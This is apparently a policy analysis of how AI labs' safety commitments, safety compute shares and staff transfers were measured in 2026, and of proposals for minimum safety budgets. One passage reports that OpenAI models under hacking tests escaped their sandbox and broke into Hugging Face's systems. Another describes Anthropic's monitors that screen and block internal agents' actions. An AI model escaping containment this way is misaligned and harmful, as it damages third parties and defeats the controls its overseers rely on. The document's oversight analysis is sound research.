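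The survey has been more successful with other questions, and companies seem more willing to admit that they lack a procedure than to give a headcount. In both years OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority if a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. It also said outside safety tests of its latest model had finished only after the model was in broad use within the company.

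### The institute as campaigner

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI as well as grading companies. On its home page, it promises to fight "for a human future" and lists the index beside campaigns such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes several prominent people who share that concern.

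The institute says in the report that the reviewers are independent experts without conflicts of interest and that they alone decide the grades. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of financial bias, but it is less convincing on shared opinions, since the institute chooses the reviewers. It also chooses the indicators, one of which is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute organised that statement, so companies get credit for supporting one of its own campaigns.

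The clearest test is to leave out existential safety, the domain closest to the institute's cause and the one with the lowest grades. Anthropic's overall score would rise to about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI's to between 2.4 and 2.5, a C+. The first four companies and the last three would keep their order. Someone who thinks existential risk is exaggerated therefore has good reason to find the grades too harsh, but little reason to reject the ranking.

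Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the top three places in the White House study and on AI Lab Watch, though in a different order each time. These rankings are only partly independent, because the AI Safety Index uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research as evidence.

Mistral, which came last, made a different complaint to Axios. It said the index penalises its practice of releasing open-weight models, which customers can download and modify, even though this lets each customer add suitable safety controls. Some indicators do favour closed models. One measures whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. But a company that releases open-weight models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had neither. Z.ai also releases open-weight models and scored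 more than twice as much as Mistral.

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He took the rise in responses, from three of seven companies to five of nine, as a sign that they cared. The increase gives his claim some support, but completing the survey earns credit in the index, so companies have a reason to answer even if they change nothing else.

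### A promise that its maker rewrites

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic drew the most criticism. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

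It is fairer to judge Anthropic's conduct by the policy in force at the time than to apply either the current or the old policy throughout. A tracker using only the current policy would find no problem, because the pledge is no longer there, while applying the old policy indefinitely would mean accusing Anthropic of breaking a promise it had openly withdrawn. A fairer tracker would keep both versions with their dates and record the withdrawal separately, so Anthropic's entry would read "withdrawn". Calling the pledge broken would require evidence that Anthropic had continued developing a model without the required safeguards before 24 February.

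However, a tracker shouldn't treat "withdrawn" as a neutral label, because people may have relied on the promise when they joined the company, invested in it or argued against regulating it. The tracker should also include the timing of the withdrawal, since a pledge to pause costs a company almost nothing until its models become dangerous, when keeping it can be very expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, so the company gave up its pledge around when keeping it might have become expensive, though this doesn't prove a motive.

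The change is defensible, because a cautious company that stops while less cautious competitors continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. The reviewers reply that such conditions spread from one company to others. If each of four companies will pause only when the others do, none of them ever has to pause first. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

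Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The institute objects that they haven't defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Stein-Perlman had asked for terms of this kind in his 2024 advice on conditional promises.

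Grades are a poor way to record this, because a reader who looked only at them would see improvement over the year in which Anthropic removed the pledge. The institute urges Anthropic to reverse the change, but it also gave the company a B- for its safety framework, the highest grade in that domain and up from a C in summer 2025. The 2026 policy does have strengths, including detailed risk thresholds and outside review of the company's risk reports. The graders had also changed, since the non-profit SaferAI did the 2025 analysis for this domain.

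Google DeepMind's own reporting has the same problem. It told the institute it had fully implemented its safety framework, while the reviewers said the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. Both statements can be true, because a framework is easier to implement fully after a difficult commitment is removed.

A tracker would have to treat a staffing promise the same way. Suppose a lab promises in January to keep safety staff at 10% of its researchers, changes this to an "aim" in June, and reports 7% in December. A tracker that kept both versions of the text would show that the lab had withdrawn its promise six months before reporting the shortfall, while one that replaced the old version in June would show only a missed target.

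### The Transparency Index and the Seoul commitments

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower than the AI Safety Index. It grades how much developers disclose about their models, using 100 indicators that cover the data and compute behind a model, the model itself and how people use it. A company can therefore get a good score by openly describing poor safety practices. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the companies and indicators can change between editions, so the drop doesn't mean that each company became less open. If companies in general are disclosing less, every tracker that relies on public documents has less information to use.

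Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Their central promise was to publish a safety framework, which is easier to check than most because anyone can see whether the document exists. SaferAI rates the quality of the published frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. METR has compared the frameworks' contents without grading them. The AI Safety Index includes the Seoul commitments as an indicator and grades the frameworks in a separate domain.

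| Who | What they assess | Evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' White House commitments, by yes-or-no indicators | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | Once |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies, by letter grades | Public documents, news reports and a company survey | About twice a year |
| Stanford's Transparency Index | Disclosure by model developers, out of 100 | What developers disclose | About once a year |
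| SaferAI | Quality of published safety frameworks | The frameworks | Updated from time to time |
| METR | Contents of safety policies, without grades | The policies | Updated from time to time |

Two Seoul signatories, Z.ai and Mistral, still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, but those two hadn't signed the Seoul commitments. A tracker of promises would list only Z.ai and Mistral as having failed to deliver. The index lowered all four companies' grades for the missing framework and raised them slightly for signing some kind of safety commitment, so Z.ai and Mistral got some credit for a promise they hadn't kept.

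Z.ai's survey answers show the risk of relying on what companies report. In 2025, the company, then called Zhipu AI, told the institute that it had published a framework and was implementing it. The same edition of the index urged the company to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul. A year later, Z.ai answered the same question by saying it had not yet published one.

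## What the labs disclosed about safety resources in 2026

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of the kinds of figures they had left out of the Future of Life Institute's survey. Most were about compute. Anthropic estimated how much of its research compute went to safety during one week in July. OpenAI gave the cost of a new monitoring system and, later, the size of a shift in compute towards safety. Anthropic also moved two groups of staff. None of this gives a headcount ratio, and the percentages are easy to misread because each is a share of a different total.

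### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Descriptions of Anthropic's safety effort had tended to be imprecise. In November 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* mentioned about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and the economic effects of AI. That figure counts teams rather than people and covers a broad range of work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "always devoted a substantial fraction of our efforts" to AI risks.

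Five days later, Anthropic published its post on measuring the pace of AI development, for which it had examined how it used its computing resources from 13 to 20 July. According to *אנתרופיק מציגה*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, about 6% of the compute for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety. For "AI-driven" R&D, the safety share was about 12%. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) report the same figures.

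Other outlets reported these figures differently. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. Scripps News gave the same range. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) also gave the 6% figure for safety, but took the 12% to be AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute, which would make it unrelated to safety.

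The first reading is almost certainly right. Four outlets agree on it, though they may have worked from the same wire story. Ghaffary's version also supports it, because her phrase about the type of research makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares, one for all R&D and one for AI-driven R&D. Only EconoTimes reports the numbers differently, and its article came out more than a month after the others. The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic also discussed limiting how much compute AI research agents may use, and anyone setting such a limit would want to know how much they use now.

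It is also wrong to report the figures as a range of "6% to 12%", because the 12% covers only AI-driven research, whose safety compute is already included in the 6% for all R&D. Both figures are shares of R&D compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers.

The two shares also imply that AI-driven research can't have used much more than half of Anthropic's R&D compute, because 12% of half is already 6% of the whole. The table shows what the numbers imply for three possible sizes of AI-driven research.

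| AI-driven research, out of 100 units of R&D compute | Safety compute within it | Safety compute in all other research | Safety share of the other research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 5.3% |
| 26 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.9% |
| 50 | 6.0 | 0 | 0% |

The middle row uses a figure from another part of the post. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its R&D work in August, meaning that the model could do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. The row is only an illustration, because 26% is a share of work, and work led by Claude may use more or less compute than other work. In every row, safety gets a larger share of the AI-driven research than of the rest. This may be because the biggest training runs use many chips and fall outside the AI-driven category. The 6% figure is the better one for the company as a whole.

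### What the 6% includes

Infobae gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of the work that Anthropic counted as safety. That is close to a narrow definition, and narrower than the "safety monitoring" in the Bloomberg version. It is less clear how Anthropic classified individual computing jobs, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A lab that used 6% of its computing on alignment and evaluations and another 6% on training with human feedback could report either 6% or 12% as safety.

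According to Business Today, Anthropic called its estimates conservative, which suggests it left out at least some doubtful cases. It also acknowledged that labs have no standard method for such measurements.

A separate measurement covered how well Anthropic monitors its AI agents. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reached a person.

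These numbers measure the amount of monitoring, not its cost. They matter for staffing ratios because people saw only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. A lab could expand this kind of oversight many times over with hardly any new staff. Even the share of compute used for safety would reflect that growth only if the lab counted the monitors as safety work.

For research, by contrast, the share of compute used for safety tends to understate the share of researchers working on it. Anthropic noted that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute, and it generally needs fewer chips than training a frontier model. The share of researchers working on safety could therefore be well above 6%. If each safety researcher used half as much compute as each of the other researchers, a 6% compute share would mean that about 11% of researchers worked on safety. If each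 used a quarter as much, the figure would be about 20%. Anthropic didn't publish the staff numbers needed to calculate the actual share, so its 6% figure neither confirms nor contradicts Glass.ai's estimate that safety staff made up about 3.4% of the workforce at four labs.

A single week is also a small sample. The start or end of one large training run could change the total a lot even if the safety teams' work stayed the same. The week in July came before both staff transfers Anthropic made later in the year, so the figure doesn't reflect them. Anthropic expected the numbers to shift if labs agreed to slow down together. It plans to publish the measurements regularly and let embedded evaluators monitor them. A second figure calculated by the same method would be more informative than the first.

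### OpenAI's overhead and its shift of compute

OpenAI disclosed its first figure after a security failure. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra performed so strongly in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own framework.

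On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It was also running a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI said it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

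So the 20% is an overhead on some of OpenAI's work, not a fifth of its compute. It is also unrelated to the 20% in the company's 2023 pledge.

The compute used for monitoring depends on how much training is being monitored. If OpenAI doubled the amount of risky training under the new system, monitoring compute would double too, even if nobody did any more safety research. Monitoring a paused training run uses no compute. A high figure could therefore mean that a lab is careful, that it does a lot of dangerous work, or both.

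The pause also makes any compute share for those weeks harder to interpret. If a lab uses 50 units of compute for R&D, 3 of them for safety, safety's share is 6%. If it then stops a 20-unit training run and uses those chips to serve customers, the share rises to 10%, although safety research still gets only 3 units. OpenAI did some extra safety work during its pause. It strengthened its research systems, had testers attack them, and used smaller training jobs to try out its safeguards. But neither the 20% nor the length of the pause shows how much extra work it did.

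In September, OpenAI's Mark Chen told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10% of compute had moved to safety work. This is closer to what an outsider would want to know, because it describes a decision about resources rather than what it takes to run one system. Even the lower figure would be a large change for a company of OpenAI's size. But outsiders can't work out safety's total share of compute from it, since a 5% shift could have raised that share from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 15%.

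How long the shift lasts also matters. OpenAI said in its August announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". If the extra compute was for work that had to be finished before training could resume, much of it may since have gone back to capabilities.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Anthropic's 6%, OpenAI's 20% and OpenAI's 5 to 10% are different kinds of disclosure, so they don't show that OpenAI was doing more. The table illustrates this by applying each kind to a hypothetical lab that has 100 units of compute, uses 50 for R&D and 50 for customers, and starts with 3 units on safety. It counts monitoring as safety work.

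| What the lab discloses | What the percentage refers to | Extra safety compute | Total safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of 6% | R&D compute | None | 3 |
| An overhead of 20% | 10 units of risky work | 2 | 5 |
| An overhead of 20% | All 50 units of R&D | 10 | 13 |
| A shift of 5 to 10% | R&D compute | 2.5 to 5 | 5.5 to 8 |
| A shift of 5 to 10% | All compute | 5 to 10 | 8 to 13 |

A 20% overhead adds 2 units if the monitoring covers 10 units of work, and 10 units if it covers 50. OpenAI said the system was for its riskiest work, so the lower end is more likely, but nobody outside the company can calculate the total without knowing how much of that work there is.

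The totals in the last four rows depend just as much on the starting point, which is the 3 units that the lab was already using for safety. If the lab had started with 10 units, a 20% overhead on the risky work would bring the total to 12, and a shift of 5 to 10% of all compute would bring it to between 15 and 20. OpenAI's two figures don't include its starting point, and Anthropic gave its 6% level without earlier figures for comparison.

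Adding OpenAI's monitoring overhead to the compute it shifted to safety could count some compute twice, because the company may have made the shift partly to run the new monitoring system. To make its figures comparable with Anthropic's, OpenAI would have to give the share of R&D compute that went to safety during a stated week, with monitoring listed separately.

### The staff Anthropic moved

In August, Anthropic made its first large transfer, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. None of them would count as safety staff under a narrow definition that covers alignment and interpretability, but those who went to security would count under a broad one. Privacy work is a more doubtful case, although Microsoft includes it in "responsible AI". Reliability, in the ordinary engineering sense, means keeping a service running, which a company would want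 regardless of any concern about AI risk.

Counting the 150 engineers as safety staff could more than double Anthropic's total. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff there in March, using a definition that included security. If all 150 engineers counted and Glass.ai could identify them, it would have found 269, even though Anthropic had no more alignment researchers.

The second transfer was closer to AI safety in the usual sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic was already taking. The company was delaying pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. Mathur adds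 that most of the employees already moved came from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (the running of finished models), and that the group now moving includes some senior technical team leaders.

If "dozens" means about 50, the two November groups total at least 150 people, or a little under 3% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at the end of September. They would be a larger share of its research staff, but Anthropic hasn't said how many researchers it has.

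Where people came from matters as well as where they went. A researcher who moves from pre-training to alignment increases one side of the comparison and reduces the other, while a product engineer who moves to security changes neither. The table below illustrates this with the lab that has 2,000 employees, 800 of them research staff. It starts with 60 alignment researchers, 140 people on evaluations and safeguards, and 200 in security and policy, who aren't part of the research staff. Each row after the first shows the effect of moving 50 people.

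| Change | Alignment, as a share of research staff | Alignment, evaluations and safeguards, as a share of research staff | All safety jobs, as a share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | 7.5% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Product engineers to security | 7.5% | 25.0% | 22.5% |
| Pre-training researchers to alignment | 13.8% | 31.3% | 22.5% |
| Pre-training researchers to security | 8.0% | 26.7% | 22.5% |

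The three moves look identical by the broadest measure, while the narrowest measure distinguishes them. But in the last row, the narrowest measure shows alignment's share rising even though the number of alignment researchers stays at 60, because moving people to security shrank the total research staff.

Anthropic's August transfer resembles the second row of the table. The November moves are an unknown mix of the third and fourth rows. Security could account for much of the November movement. According to Mathur, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, both of which take a lot of engineering work.

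There is also some risk that labs will relabel other staff as safety staff. One of Anthropic's projects is to improve its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and its pre-training data so that the next model is better aligned. A reinforcement learning engineer who joins that project may do much the same job as before, with a different goal. That goal could matter a great deal to the finished model, so it would be unfair to dismiss the work as a change of title. But better environments may also make a model more capable, so a strict definition of safety staff would exclude some of these people.

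### How long the transfers will last

Neither the August nor the November figure comes with a length of time, so the amount of safety work each represents is unclear. If 150 people move for six weeks, they contribute about 17 person-years of work, compared with 150 if they stay for a year. A count taken in December would be the same in both cases.

The timing of the November moves suggests that some of them may be temporary. With pre-training put off until January, staff who would have launched the run have less to do, so lending them to safety projects disrupts the company's other work less than it would during training. Once the run begins, the company will need many of them back. However, Amodei said the delay would be extended if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In the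 essay, he also described the company's voluntary actions as "steps which we hope to formalize over time", but that hope applies to the actions as a whole and doesn't commit Anthropic to keeping anyone in a particular job.

The transfers also came while capability research was speeding up. A few weeks before the essay, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. If so, moving a few dozen people off pre-training and reinforcement learning may slow capabilities less than it would have in 2025, because AI systems can take over some of their work. The same systems can also help the people who moved to safety, so the net effect is hard to judge from headcount alone.

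OpenAI has no similar transfer to assess. Its known staff changes in 2026 were reorganisations, which may have increased or reduced the number of people working on safety. Chen's figure doesn't show which, since a lab can give its existing safety researchers more chips without moving anyone.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In September, Anthropic suggested that other labs publish comparable measurements, so it presumably knew of no figures from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for the share of compute used for safety. Google DeepMind and Meta also did not give the size of their safety teams in their answers to the Future of Life Institute, and xAI's latest safety staff figure is the four full-time equivalents it reported in 2025.

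The labs' leaders have been more willing to take a position on the speed of AI development. Globes reports that within days of Amodei's call for a slowdown, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe, according to Ghaffary. A company could hold either position without disclosing what it spends on safety.

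Anthropic hopes its example will change this. Amodei argues that good practices spread through recruitment, and he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. The same approach could work for the share of compute given to safety teams, because a researcher choosing between two labs may well care about it. But the researcher would need figures for both labs, calculated the same way. With only Anthropic's 6%, they couldn't tell whether it was high or low for the industry.

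## Proposals for a minimum share of budget or compute

Anthropic's 6% would be easier to judge if there were an agreed minimum to compare it with. The best-known proposal is a third of research budgets, and a more recent one is a quarter of compute. The two requirements would also take effect at different times.

### A third of research budgets

In October 2023, a week before the first international AI safety summit, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton published a policy paper with 22 other academics and experts. The technology site VentureBeat reported that the paper called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". The paper described that amount as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

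A later version appeared in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024, with 25 authors. The University of Oxford's announcement, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, omits the one-third share from its main list of recommendations for governments. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author from the University of Toronto, mentions it in her remarks there, calling a third "the minimum" for companies and public funders.

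Hadfield's reason was that labs spend far less on safety than on making AI more capable. The announcement also includes an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. Both points support spending more on safety, but neither is a reason to choose a third over a quarter or a half. The word "comparable" doesn't justify a third either, because a lab that spent a third of its research budget on safety and the rest on capabilities would still spend twice as much on capabilities.

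The total research budget is also hard to use because it combines salaries, chips and data, and outsiders rarely see a full breakdown. "Safety and ethical use" is a broad category, and a company could fill much of it with work on privacy and fairness, as Microsoft does with "responsible AI". The same share also applies to governments, although an agency that funds AI for weather forecasting has less reason than a frontier lab to spend a third on safety.

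VentureBeat mentions one critic, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He argued that current risks didn't call for such urgent measures, which is an objection more to the general alarm than to the figure of a third. The best-known recent agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, sets no amount of compute for safety research, as Gan points out. Six AI and chip companies signed it in September 2026, and it covers monitoring, internal controls and independent auditors.

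The 2024 paper also proposed government rules that would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and loosen if progress slows. The proposed one-third share had no such trigger and would have applied immediately.

### A quarter of compute at a set capability level

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, combined a share with a trigger. ptd is the username of someone who posts on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI safety. The proposal is one forum author's post, published on 19 November, and it drew little response.

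ptd proposes that labs promise to put 25% of their compute into safety by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and to raise the share as capabilities increase further. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. ptd would also accept government pressure on companies to do this.

The 25% is the midpoint of a range from nuclear power, where ptd says safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The 205 points come from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 to 6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack was GPT-6 Astra, which ptd puts at 169 points. ptd gets from 169 to 205 by assuming that danger doubles with every 5 points.

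These assumptions are enough to reproduce the threshold. Chernobyl did between 117 and 233 times as much damage as the hack, which is about seven or eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points. Adding those to 169 gives 203 to 208.

The nuclear analogy is loose in several ways. Capital cost is what a company pays to build a plant, including safety equipment such as containment structures and backup cooling. Engineers know roughly what this equipment has to withstand, so they can design it to a standard, and the share of capital cost that goes to safety is a result of meeting that standard. Nobody has an equivalent standard for a highly capable AI model, and much of the compute would go to finding out what works. A lab could devote 25% to safety and still have no reliable safeguard, or find a good one with 10%.

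The damage comparison is weaker still. It compares the worst nuclear power accident in history with one theft, and its rule that danger doubles every 5 points is a guess. The guess is based on an observation that 5 points used to correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. ptd calls the assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate".

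Even if the assumptions are right, the promise would take effect very late. At 205 points, models would be about 150 times as dangerous as Astra on ptd's scale, and close to the 210 points at which a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project places AI that outperforms top human experts. ptd admits that 25% at that stage "seems like a bad joke" compared with stricter plans, such as Dean and Larsen's, which includes an example where capabilities research falls from about two-thirds of compute to a fifth.

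ptd's defence is that companies might actually agree to a moderate demand, and that it would set a precedent for a more demanding pause later. That is a sensible political argument, but a lab could sign such a promise today without moving a single chip. One advantage is that an outside organisation calculates the index, so a lab couldn't decide for itself whether it had reached the trigger. But Epoch can only score models that somebody has tested on its benchmarks, and a lab's strongest model may be one that it hasn't released.

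### Moving resources after a threshold

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a trigger but no fixed share. Its 2026 report examines a letter from that July in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The institute found the word "pacing" vague and suggested a more exact meaning.

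Under its version, somebody would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff away from that research. The lab could move them to serving customers and building new applications, or to work that makes further automation safer. That work includes improving the models themselves and strengthening society's defences, for example against cyberattacks.

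The argument for waiting is that restrictions on AI research do harm, for example by delaying medical discoveries, and the institute thinks the size of the danger is still uncertain. A threshold could also help people who disagree reach a compromise, because someone who doubts that automated research will ever become dangerous loses little by agreeing to a rule that applies only if it does. The institute also fears that without a prepared plan, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

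But the plan doesn't yet set a threshold or a share of resources to move, and without those numbers it isn't a commitment. A lab could also comply by moving all the freed compute to customers rather than to safety research. That might still reduce the danger by slowing the riskiest research, but it wouldn't guarantee safety teams any resources.

The choice of threshold would affect when the minimum applies. According to the institute, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR has AI automating more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. Yet as of August 2026, Epoch's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities. A threshold based on how much research AI does could be met within a few years, while one based on faster progress might not be met until much later, if at all. With the latter, a lab might have little time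 to move its resources if progress accelerated suddenly.

The institute leaves open how much time policymakers have and whether the government should try to influence where the resources go. For now it recommends preparation, including at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that would write guidelines on the risks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of their report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that their version of pacing will be impossible without such preparation, though they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

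### Who gives up the compute

A lab that promises safety a minimum share of compute can still choose what to cut to reach it. The hypothetical lab has 100 units of compute, of which 50 go to customers, 47 to capability research and 3 to safety. Suppose it promises safety a third of its R&D compute. It could move 13.7 units from capability research to safety (a 29% cut to capability research), or it could leave capability research alone and move 20.5 units from customers to safety. The lab would keep its promise either way, but only the first option would slow the development of more capable models.

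Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to work out which source is better. It covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

A regulator tries to minimise the probability of catastrophe, which here means a permanent loss of human control over AI, within two limits. In the baseline, customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab.

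If a lab takes the extra safety compute from what it uses to serve customers, more capable models still arrive on the same dates. Safety researchers have more chips but no extra time, and customers get less service.

Taking compute for safety from capability research delays each new level of capability. Halving the compute for capability research postpones the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because research slows by less than half and the lab's stock of chips keeps growing. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level, but it also exposes people to the risks at each level for longer. In the baseline, the extra learning matters more than the longer exposure, so a unit of compute reduces the danger by 25% more if it comes from capability research than from customers.

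But the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the period is over. If customers could use all those chips immediately, the wait would hurt them more than reduced service now, so the compute for safety should come from customer service. If they couldn't use them, the wait would matter little, and some of the compute should come from capability research as well. The answer changes when customers can use about 63.5% of the lab's compute after the period ends.

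The answer also depends on capability research's starting share of compute. When that share is above 64%, taking a little away causes so little delay that capability research is the better source of compute in either case. Gan compares this threshold with Anthropic's stock-market filing, which shows that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. He concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. This is plausible but not certain, because the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use of its models. In 2025 the corresponding figure was at least 62%, just below the threshold.

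### From 75 to 51 percent

In the baseline, the regulator can raise safety's share of compute from 5% to a constant 14.8%, taking the compute from customers. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. If the share can change over time, the probability falls to 51%. In that case, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and lowers the share in steps, returning to 5% halfway to the final level of capability. Early safety work takes less away from customers because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models at that point, and it protects against nearly all the danger still to come.

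The table gives the probability of catastrophe for three limits on what customers can lose. In the last two columns, the regulator can also cut capability research.

| Services customers can lose | Fixed share, customers pay | Changing share, customers pay | Changing share, research may pay, customers can use all freed chips | Changing share, research may pay, customers can use none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
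| 11.5% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Cutting capability research makes almost no difference at the smallest limit but a big difference at the largest, where customers have so little compute left that taking more from them becomes very costly.

These percentages follow from Gan's assumptions and are not evidence about how much safety research reduces risk. The 75% and the judgement that a more cautious approach would lower it to 40% both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treated that approach as a 12-month pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would have this effect. Because Gan assumed that an extra year of safety work removes almost half of the risk, the result that more safety compute is valuable is to be expected.

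The same kind of plan lowers the probability to 14% when it starts from 25% instead of 75%. Gan says his numbers aren't estimates. In one variation, he assumed that the danger continues after the period ends, and the probability of catastrophe stayed at about 99% under a fixed share chosen for the baseline limit.

The timing result is more useful for judging the other proposals because it conflicts with ptd's. ptd wants safety's share to rise as models become more capable, while in Gan's best plan it starts high and falls. ptd's threshold of 205 points is also close to the end of Gan's period, long after his plan returns safety's share to 5%.

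The difference depends largely on whether early safety research stays useful. Gan's baseline assumes that knowledge gained from weaker models works just as well on stronger ones. To reverse his result, safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period, and do so fast enough to outweigh the benefits of starting early. Someone who thinks researchers can't learn much about highly capable AI until they have it to study would have good reason to prefer a rising share.

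### Promising a share in advance

A lab that commits to a share does so before anyone knows how well the safety research will work. Gan tested how much this uncertainty matters under 13 sets of assumptions. In some, safety research was less productive, or its results were less useful for stronger models. In three, safety work also advanced capability. For each set, he compared a fixed share chosen in advance with the best fixed share for someone who already knew the facts.

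In the ten cases where safety work didn't advance capability, committing early raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at the baseline limit. The increase was small because a given share reduces service to customers by the same amount, and causes the same delay, whether or not the research succeeds, so the regulator knows in advance which shares fall within the limit. The ranking of those shares also barely changed between cases.

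That no longer holds when safety work also makes models more capable. If a lab moves 10 units from capability research to safety and half of the new work still improves its models, capability research has in effect lost only 5 units. The lab could have given safety a higher share, so its promise was too low. In this case, if customers can use all the freed chips, the worst loss from committing early is 5.9 percentage points. Knowing in advance whether safety work advances capability would remove that loss, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce it.

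Gan's result is a reason for anyone setting a minimum share to decide how to classify work such as reinforcement learning from human feedback before arguing over the exact percentage.

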